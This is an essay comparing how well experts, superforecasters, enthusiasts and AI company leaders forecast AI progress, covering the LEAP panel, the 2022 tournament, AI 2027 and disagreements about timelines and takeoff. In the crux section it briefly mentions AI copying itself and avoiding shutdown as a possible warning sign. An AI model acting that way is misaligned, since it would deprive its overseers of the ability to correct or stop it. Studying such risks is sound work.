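Specialists in theoretical computer science disagree about how soon the field's biggest open question, P versus NP, will be settled. The question is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most theorists think the answer is no, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026, after a run of AI results in the field, Scott Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far". In December, Lance Fortnow repeated an old prediction: "I won't see a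 proof in my lifetime by man or machine".

Aaronson and Fortnow are both leading complexity theorists who believe that P and NP are different. Aaronson also knows the obstacles unusually well, because he helped prove that a broad family of methods can't settle the question. Their disagreement is therefore unlikely to come from a difference in knowledge of the task. Fortnow judges the problem by the ideas people have now, and he sees no good approach to a proof. Aaronson puts more weight on how quickly AI has been solving other problems. That trend doesn't guarantee that AI will find an approach nobody can see yet, but the lack of a visible approach was also a reason to doubt some of the results that AI has since produced.

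The two predictions are also hard to score. A proof in 2030 would show that Fortnow was wrong, but Aaronson's "not far" has no date, so no result that year would show that he was wrong.

### When caution was right

Radiology is the usual example of the opposite error. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz thought instead that radiologists who used AI would replace those who didn't. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

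Hinton understood the trend in image recognition as well as anyone, but he didn't know the radiologist's job. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to other doctors, decide which scans a patient needs and take responsibility when a finding is ambiguous. A program that performs well on one hospital's images may also do worse on images from another hospital's scanner.

The record on self-driving cars is less clear, because specialists made both optimistic and cautious forecasts. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who was leading Google's self-driving car project, hoped that his eleven-year-old son would never need a driving licence. A year later he said that self-driving cars might take anywhere from three to thirty years to arrive. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened its driverless taxis to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other cities, but most vehicles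 still have human drivers. AI researchers also became more cautious. In the AI Impacts surveys, they gave later dates for automating the work of truck drivers in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, but earlier dates for automating the work of AI researchers.

Driving shows why a good demonstration can mislead people who don't know the task. Suppose a car handles 9,999 miles out of 10,000 without trouble. It would look flawless on almost any test ride, but someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have a problem about once a year, possibly at motorway speed.

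Failed attempts matter less in mathematics, because a proof checker can discard any number of them. Specialists' cautious forecasts have held up better where each failure has serious consequences and the work involves patients, traffic or manual work.

But the cautious radiologists were right about employment, while the virologists and AI researchers were wrong about what AI could do. A radiologist who said in 2016 that AI would never match people at spotting tumours on a scan may have been quite wrong and still kept the job. Takeoff depends more on what AI can do than on employment, so the survival of radiology jobs is weaker evidence against takeoff than it first appears.

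These cases can't show how often specialists are right, either. People remember Hinton's prediction because it failed so publicly, and the virology forecast because models had overtaken it by the time it appeared. Nobody seems to have collected and scored specialists' forecasts across many fields. Specialists may now be erring in the other direction, since 97.6% of the 250 people in an OpenAI survey expected AI to bring an important discovery in their field sooner, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). But they were asked to imagine a discovery that would otherwise take ten years, and saving even a week would count as sooner.

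### Letting specialists grade instead of forecast

To combine the two kinds of knowledge, specialists can judge AI's present work and leave the extrapolation to others. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, who graded AI's attempts at text-based tasks from their own occupations. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60% of the time in the spring of 2024 and over 70% by the summer of 2025. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030.

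A straight line through those two figures would pass 100% before 2030, so a forecaster has to extrapolate something else, such as the odds of success. These rose from 1.5 to 1 (60%) to 2.3 to 1 (70%), or about 42% a year. Another four and a half years at that rate would bring them to about 11 to 1, or 92%. The workers only have to recognise acceptable work, which doesn't require knowing how to make this projection.

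The result depends on what counts as acceptable. Mertens and colleagues asked for "minimally sufficient quality", and a specialist's standard is often much stricter. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher tested AI on tasks from his own work, including rebuilding a web interface for an economic model with more than forty parameters. He counted a task as done only if he would want to use the output. He forecast that AI would be able to do the tasks in early 2029, but he didn't expect to lose his job by then.

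Frontier labs could apply this method to the part of AI research that people still do. Experienced researchers would grade proposals for what to study next, without knowing whether each came from an AI agent or a colleague. They would repeat this every few months, and someone with no stake in the answer would extrapolate the trend.

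## Whose forecasts of AI progress have come closest?

Anyone who extrapolates the trend should have a record of doing it well. Several groups now have a track record on AI, because deadlines have passed on forecasts they made in 2022 or later. Most of these forecasts are about benchmarks, the standard sets of problems researchers use to compare models.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, tried to persuade each other, and could then revise their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades them on the first 38 questions with known outcomes.

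Four of those outcomes were AI results. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. In July 2025 AI also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
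|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters and the experts both expected too little AI progress, and the superforecasters expected less. On average, the experts gave the actual results about 2.5 times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

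The size of this gap depends on whether the four results were independent. If they were, multiplying the probabilities in each column shows the experts' forecasts to be about 65 times as good. But better language models produced all four, and if the results count as a single surprise, the experts' advantage is closer to a factor of 2.5, which a group could easily get by luck.

On the climate questions, superforecasters and experts instead overestimated progress. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

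In both AI and green technology, the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI, which improved quickly, and less accurate about green technology, which didn't. To choose the more accurate group in 2022, someone would have needed to know already which field was about to improve quickly.

Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, Tetlock found much the same with political experts decades earlier.

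The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, but even the median didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

Some of the experts' advantage on AI may have come from hearing about a new result before their forecasts were due. In July 2022, around the time the superforecasters were making their first set of forecasts, Google's Minerva model raised the record MATH score from 7% to 50%. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, points out that those forecasts gave only a 5% chance that the best score would exceed 55% in 2024.

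Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had also made his own forecasts. He ranked himself about level with Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, and put both ahead of the tournament's AI experts, followed by its superforecasters. The outcomes for 2024 weren't yet known, so he judged the tournament forecasts by how plausible they were according to Metaculus's predictions a year later. He was therefore using Metaculus as the standard for a ranking that included Metaculus. But the later results support his ranking of the experts above the superforecasters.

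A year earlier, Steinhardt had thought experts were underestimating progress even more than professional forecasters were. He suspects the difference is effort, because his earlier impression came from hallway conversations, while the experts he graded in 2023 had written down numbers and had a little money at stake. Experts' offhand remarks about AI may be a poor guide to what they would forecast after an hour's thought.

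### A panel that forecasts every month

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The institute sends the panel's 339 experts new questions every month and plans to continue for at least three years. It writes down in advance exactly how it will settle each question, and pays people more for accurate forecasts. In the first three rounds, the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

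*Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, lists who takes part:

| Group | Members | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors |
| AI industry | 76 | 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
| Policy specialists | 119 | Mostly from think tanks and research institutes |
| Superforecasters | 60 | Top performers in geopolitical tournaments |
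| General public | About 1,400 | Mostly engaged participants in earlier studies |

None of these groups consists of practitioners, so LEAP can't show whether working software engineers forecast AI better or worse than researchers do.

One of the experts' clearest misses was on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

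A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test was small. It had 15 hard problems, and the four best models had each solved one when the institute asked its question. GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33%. The median expert's forecast of 14% for 2026 amounts to about two problems, so it was three too low. The reader added that the earlier models had solved three different problems between them, which makes the jump to five look less dramatic. The 33% is therefore not a precise measure, but the forecast for 2030 was still much too low.

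Forecasters made a similar error on FrontierMath, which has more problems. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Models reached 94% in September 2026.

In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, LEAP asked for forecasts of METR's time horizons at an 80% success rate. These are much shorter than the better-known 50% horizons, because a model that completes half of its sixteen-hour tasks may be reliable only on tasks of a few hours. When the survey opened, the 80% record was an hour and a half. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR announced that Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

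The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had instead been more cautious than experts. Over nine months, superforecasters also raised their average forecast of how much AI will change society by 2040 by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, while experts raised theirs by 0.20. The superforecasters had started lower and still ended slightly below the experts.

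The experts' two time-horizon forecasts fit together oddly. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December requires the horizon to double about every seven months, roughly what it had done in the past. Going from 3.4 hours to eight by the end of 2030 requires it to double only once every three years or so. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling about every 20 months after 2026. Both groups, in other words, extended the trend to the end of the year and then expected it to slow down sharply. (Combining medians from two questions is rough, and it can produce a bend that no single forecaster had in mind.)

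### Does the panel separate lab staff from professors?

Any differences between the forecasts of LEAP's industry members and those of its computer scientists and economists are small. They ought to be larger if researchers at AI companies expect much faster change than academics. *Introducing LEAP* reports 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, of which 32 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20. The institute calls 32 similar to chance, which is slightly generous, though the comparisons overlap and nobody can say exactly how many to expect.

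This result fits poorly with the idea that economists are sceptical about AI and industry staff are enthusiastic. It conflicts less with Field and colleagues' interviews, because only about a quarter of LEAP's industry members work at the five leading companies, one of which mainly makes chips, and most of LEAP's early questions were about things like test scores, electricity use and investment. A lab researcher and a professor could agree about electricity use in 2030 and still disagree completely about whether AI will be running the experiments by then.

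The people who joined may also be unusual. Murphy and colleagues had 1,640 names on their full industry list, and 57 of those people had completed a survey. They adjusted the results to make the members resemble the people they had set out to reach, and their main conclusions stayed the same. This kind of adjustment can correct for job and seniority, but not for whatever makes some engineers more willing than others to fill in a monthly questionnaire.

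The LEAP material shows a large gap between the whole panel and the heads of the AI companies. Dario Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all people at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. The panel's median expert puts general AI, by the institute's own demanding definition, at 2050.

### When the enthusiasts forecast

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey for people who follow the subject closely. It recruited 421 of them, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, to predict what would happen by the end of 2025. They were fairly junior and far more bullish than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

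| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

(On RE-Bench, 1 is the level set by human experts. The result comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, so the true best may have been higher.)

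Apart from the one for Cybench, these forecasts are good, and one of them was too high. The enthusiasts correctly expected several scores to rise more in a year than many experts would have thought possible.

They underestimated revenue. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the total was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct one was about $6.4 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew to 4.8 times the correct starting figure. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its biological and chemical risk rating to "high", which it did.

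Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher scores for 2025 than the others did, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with longer timelines did very slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance.

*AI 2027*, a more aggressive forecast published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might take over AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of progress in the scenario actually took about 18 months. By July they had more data and raised the figure to about 75%, or 16 months. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion instead of the predicted $18 billion.

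The item on their scorecard most relevant to takeoff is how much AI speeds up AI research. It was behind schedule, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had decided that they had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025. So the scenario was nearly right about what customers would pay but too optimistic about the research speed-up, on which the rest of its story depends. They graded it before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which would probably have improved the grade.

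### The mathematics problem due in 2054

In December 2024, AI Impacts again asked when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, and the median answer was about 2054. The Navier–Stokes solution came about 28 years before that.

The equivalent answer in the 2023 survey had been 2050. After another year in which AI got much better at mathematics, researchers moved the date four years later, to 2054. The change may only reflect who answered, but the respondents clearly hadn't noticed how close AI was.

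LEAP's experts did better, giving a 60% chance of a solution by 2040, although their question also counted solutions that AI had only "substantially" helped to find. A quarter of them put the chance below 30%. The writer Benjamin Todd, a panel member more bullish than most, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

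AI researchers do not always expect too little. AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, asked them about 32 milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* noted that many were expected within ten years and would show how reliable the experts were. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the ones that had come due and judged the researchers' expectations "just right" overall. AI had by then learned to write school essays but not to fold laundry. Forecasts can look well judged on average even if they expect some skills, such as writing, too late and others, such as folding laundry, too early.

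### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared all these groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous year and a half. By his reckoning, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were the main exception, and were only a little too optimistic.

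Todd also graded his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025. He gives two reasons for such errors. First, AI had started improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. Second, he misread low scores. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled the number of problems it can solve, so a forecaster should perhaps expect another doubling, where many people would expect another gain of two percentage points.

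Todd's kindest verdict is on the company leaders, but it needs some qualification. His rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months happened in six to 18, so some events took up to three times as long as forecast. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, something promised in two years could take six. In a debate about takeoff, that delay is most of the difference between the believers and the moderate sceptics.

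The result also depends on which forecasts one chooses. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September, five of its 11 predictions had come due, and only one of them, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code in 2025. Someone who read only this list would think that the industry's leaders were very poor forecasters.

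Amodei's prediction about code was wrong for 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 it had come true at Anthropic, his own company, but not among web developers in general. A grader could reasonably call the forecast a year late or still false, depending on whose code counts. LEAP's questions avoid this problem because the institute sets the grading rules beforehand. Nobody sets such rules for the predictions company leaders make in interviews and essays.

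### Where caution held up

Forecasters who were much too cautious about AI's progress in mathematics were roughly right about its economic effects. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

The surprise about revenue is consistent with this. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two had reached $100 billion by July. That equals only about a third of one per cent of American GDP, so a company's sales can grow fivefold in a year without showing up in national statistics.

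The relevant record depends on the question. An employer who wants to know how many programmers will have jobs in three years should listen to the people who predicted little change. But those people deserve no special trust on takeoff, for the same reason that the survival of radiology jobs is little evidence about it.

The optimists also deserve less credit than their scores suggest, because 18 months is a short time and the questions overlap. The same few models raised the scores on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks, and brought in the revenue. Counting each result as a separate success treats them as independent, which is the same mistake as multiplying the tournament's four probabilities. Someone who always expects technology to move quickly will do well in a period of fast progress, but would have done badly on hydrogen, or on self-driving cars in 2015.

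Superforecasters' reputation has suffered the most. They did worse than the experts on AI in 2022, and in Todd's comparison they did about as badly as the public. But their more recent time-horizon forecasts predicted faster progress than the experts' did. LEAP's results so far don't show that superforecasters are slower to learn from their mistakes, and if anything, they have revised their forecasts more than the experts have.

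### From next year's scores to takeoff

The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to believe. But in the 2022 tournament, people who had done well on the settled questions were about as worried about the risks of the century, including those from AI, as people who had done badly; the correlations were all close to zero. These were forecasts of risk, not of takeoff speed, but the AI Digest results suggest the same difficulty, since people with short and long timelines were about equally good at predicting 2025.

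LEAP has asked one question that comes fairly close to takeoff. It describes a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and outdoes any human software engineer. At first the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of this. It corrected its report after readers objected that the question had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched reality. An expert could answer 23% to that question and still think it very unlikely that a majority would choose the rapid scenario.

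Long-range forecasts are also impossible to grade if forecasters keep pushing the date back as time passes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the possibility that researchers' move to 2047 partly reflects an old habit of placing general AI 15 to 25 years in the future.

Some people are overconfident in their forecasts of AI progress. In late 2024 the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini invited readers of his website to make forecasts about AI for 2027 and 2030, giving ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On one question, about how well AI would do in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no result could fall within more than half of them. Carlini (2025) found similar overconfidence among people who expected mass unemployment and people who thought AI was a passing fad.

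More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the experts will again have been less wrong. Otherwise the superforecasters will score slightly better, but that will be almost no evidence of which group understands takeoff.

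## Why do experts who see the same evidence still disagree about timelines?

Forecasters who roughly agree about next year's test scores can still differ by decades about when general AI will arrive. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. Assuming it arrives this century, the median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

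The institute's definition requires a system that anyone can buy to outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, and on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. Running it can cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. An AI that could do everything an AI researcher does but was no better than an average divorce lawyer wouldn't qualify, so, as with HLMI, an intelligence explosion could happen before the definition is met.

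The date also makes AGI sound closer than the panel predicted, because the median expert gave AGI only an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Allowing for that, the chance of AGI by 2050 is very roughly 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. The panel was also forecasting when more than half of its own members would agree that AGI exists, so AGI could arrive some years before the date they gave if experts are slow to agree.

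### How much of this is disagreement?

The range from 2039 to 2065 shows how unsure the typical expert is, not how far apart the experts are. Murphy and colleagues separated the two for the panel's first three surveys. Across all the questions that let people express uncertainty, each person's own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variation and disagreement between people for 51%. The AGI date wasn't among these questions, so its split could be different.

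The calculation adds up variances, or average squared distances from the mean. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 2035, another expects it in 2055, and each has a standard deviation of 10 years. Each forecaster's own variance is 100. Their dates are each 10 years from the average, 2045, which adds another 100. The total variance is 200, half from their own uncertainty and half from their disagreement, and the combined standard deviation is about 14 years. If they both settled on 2045, the standard deviation would fall only to 10 years. With a 49–51 split, ending every disagreement on the panel would reduce the standard deviation by less than a third.

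Experts disagreed more on some subjects than on others. Disagreement accounted for 59% of the variation in forecasts of how much of the revenue from new drugs in 2030 would come from drugs discovered with AI, but 47% for robotaxis' share of ride-hailing trips. In the older AI Impacts data, Adamczewski calculates that a quarter of the researchers gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

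In their written reasons, two LEAP experts drew opposite conclusions from the same few years of progress. One thought that progress since ChatGPT's release gave no grounds for expecting rapid progress over the next five years. The other called progress over the last three years "qualitatively immense" and thought the next five could bring highly autonomous systems.

Participants also changed their forecasts in different directions as more evidence came in. When the institute repeated its question about AI's effect on society by 2040, the averages rose. But 11% of participants lowered their forecast by more than a point on the ten-point scale, while 15% raised theirs by more than a point.

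### Choosing the respondents

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, surveyed attendees. Fifty-nine agreed to make their answers public.

| | AI safety leaders | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| 25% chance by | 2030 | 2039 |
| 50% chance by | 2033 | 2050 |
| Jobs AI must be able to do | Over 90% of all jobs, including physical ones | Every mainly non-physical job |
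| Dates assume AGI arrives this century | No | Yes |

The latest date that any of the 59 gave for a 50% chance was 2045, five years before the LEAP median.

The definitions don't easily explain this. The safety leaders had to include physical jobs, and some said this made their dates later, one of them by one to three years. But AI can fail at almost a tenth of all jobs and still meet their definition, which also doesn't depend on a panel's vote.

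Selection explains more of the disagreement. People who think AGI is half a century away have less reason to spend their careers preparing for it, and the organisers of a summit on existential risk are less likely to invite them. A pollster could therefore get almost any date between 2033 and 2050 by changing the proportions of the two groups. As with the staff of frontier labs, this selection doesn't show that the guests are wrong.

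Some people who don't work on AI safety also give early dates. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected "AGI-like systems" within a few years and superintelligence soon after. However, "AGI-like systems" is a looser phrase than either definition in the table, and officials who answer a survey about AI may be unusually impressed by the technology.

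### When 23% doesn't mean a 23% chance

Some apparent opinions result from how the question is worded. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the forecast date in the AI Impacts survey by 69 years. LEAP's first survey also had a problem, though a subtler one.

Murphy and colleagues first reported a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But the figure meant that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario over a moderate and a slow one. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal used examples like the following to show how much such a share can differ from a probability.

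Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. On average, she should expect 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20%, or 34%, of the panel to choose it. The institute scores answers by their squared error, so 34% is also the answer that should earn her the best score.

Nobody can now tell which question respondents thought they were answering. The description of the scenarios ran to more than three pages, and the institute did not repeat its question at the end. At least one superforecaster has admitted to answering with an ordinary probability. The institute's own researchers also confused the questions, so other respondents probably did too.

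The institute corrected its report but defended the question. In 2030 people may still argue about whether progress was rapid, but the institute can count votes, so it can score the forecasts and pay people for accuracy. That is a good reason to ask about votes, though the institute could also have asked for a plain probability, as titotal suggests, which would have added only one line. The institute also pointed out that its main findings rest on many other questions.

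The scenarios also gave no option to respondents who expected less progress than the slow one described. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. The word "slow" may have led respondents to think that nobody sensible would want a lower option. Other panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

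### Eight weeks of argument

Some of the disagreement would remain even with better wording, and might remain after more conversation too. In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, and reported the result in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 concerned participants were specialists, recommended by people in effective altruism and at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

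They argued mainly about the risk of existential catastrophe, which the institute defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. These are the median forecasts:

| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100 (before the debate) | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same (after the debate) | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI outperforms human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
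| AI does severe harm within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

By the end, the sceptics' estimates had moved by 0.02 percentage points. The concerned group's estimates moved more, but not always because of the sceptics. Of the six people who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

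Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the cause, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both sides expected powerful AI to arrive this century, but they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to replace people as the main force in the world by 2045, and the sceptics expected this four centuries later. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people. This gap is about as close as the project came to measuring views on takeoff, and the institute says it can't yet fully explain it.

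Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds about the risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average.

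That is a tiny change for one of the best questions they could find. The institute illustrates how this happens with a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and sees a 20% chance of some warning sign by 2030. If the sign appears, she raises her estimate to 3.4%, which is more than triple but still far below 20%. If it doesn't, she lowers her estimate to 0.4%.

Progress in many AI abilities, and AI's near-term effects on the economy, were weak cruxes. So both sides could have watched models solve famous mathematical problems in 2026 and still disagreed almost as much as before. One of the more informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is mostly because people trust their peers' reasoning and would take a change of mind as a sign of surprising news. But if everyone waits for their peers to change their minds first, opinions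 may take a long time to shift.

The twenty-two people were chosen because they disagreed, so we can't tell from them how experts in general respond to argument. The arguments were also about catastrophe, and a person might accept a fast takeoff while thinking it would end well.

### What would researchers have to see?

In a pilot study from August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting. They asked each person how likely AI progress was to triple in pace, so that AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

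METR measured progress in effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better methods. Growth in effective compute is how many times more compute than the old model used the old methods would have needed to match the new model. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and its methods need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

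| Chance of a threefold acceleration | AI forecasting experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no assumptions | 20% | 8% |
| If AI does better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Under this condition the gap nearly disappears, almost entirely because the superforecasters change their forecasts. Presumably many of them had doubted that AI could complete such projects in time. The experts' half-point change is harder to interpret. If they already expected AI to manage the projects, they would have learned little from the condition. Or they may have thought the main limits were elsewhere, since both groups considered a much faster build-up of physical computing unlikely.

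Shorter tasks didn't have this effect. Both groups said they would learn little from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of research problems that take about a day, because many already expected it by 2027. One participant thought the test left out novelty and open-ended planning, and another thought companies would end up training for it. But the groups disagreed again when METR asked them to suppose that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the AI experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained very doubtful.

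The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about what a threefold acceleration would do to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts generally thought a threefold acceleration implied AGI. The superforecasters were split on that, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

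METR calls the results suggestive at most. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and their individual estimates sometimes differed by factors of thousands. The deadline is also tight, because the last two-year period that could count begins around the end of 2026. METR later assessed Anthropic's recent pace as about twice its earlier one, which isn't fast enough. However, that assessment used a later starting point and measured benchmark scores instead of effective compute.

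### Different starting points

People can see the same evidence, reason correctly and end up further apart. Suppose a new result is five times as likely if a fast takeoff is coming as it is if one isn't. Someone who gave a fast takeoff a 1% chance should now give it about 5%, and someone who gave it 30% should now give it about 68%. Both have multiplied their odds by five, but the gap between them has grown from 29 percentage points to 63.

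Experts' starting points depend on what they think AI resembles. In the 2023 debate, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after people arrived. Benchmark results can't show which comparison is right. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted a demonstration.

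Many people who expect a takeoff soon start from trends in AI itself. The philosopher Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that METR's 50% time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three or four months since 2024. The horizon was about 16 hours in May 2026. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach a month of full-time work (167 hours) in the spring of 2028 and a year of work (2,000 hours) in mid-2030. If it doubled every four months, it would reach a month of work in the summer of 2027 and a year in the autumn of 2028.

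People who extend the same graph can differ by nearly two years, depending on where they start the line. They disagree much more with people who think the graph measures the wrong thing. Mowshowitz reads METR's assessment of Anthropic as implying, on a "naive extrapolation", that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear.

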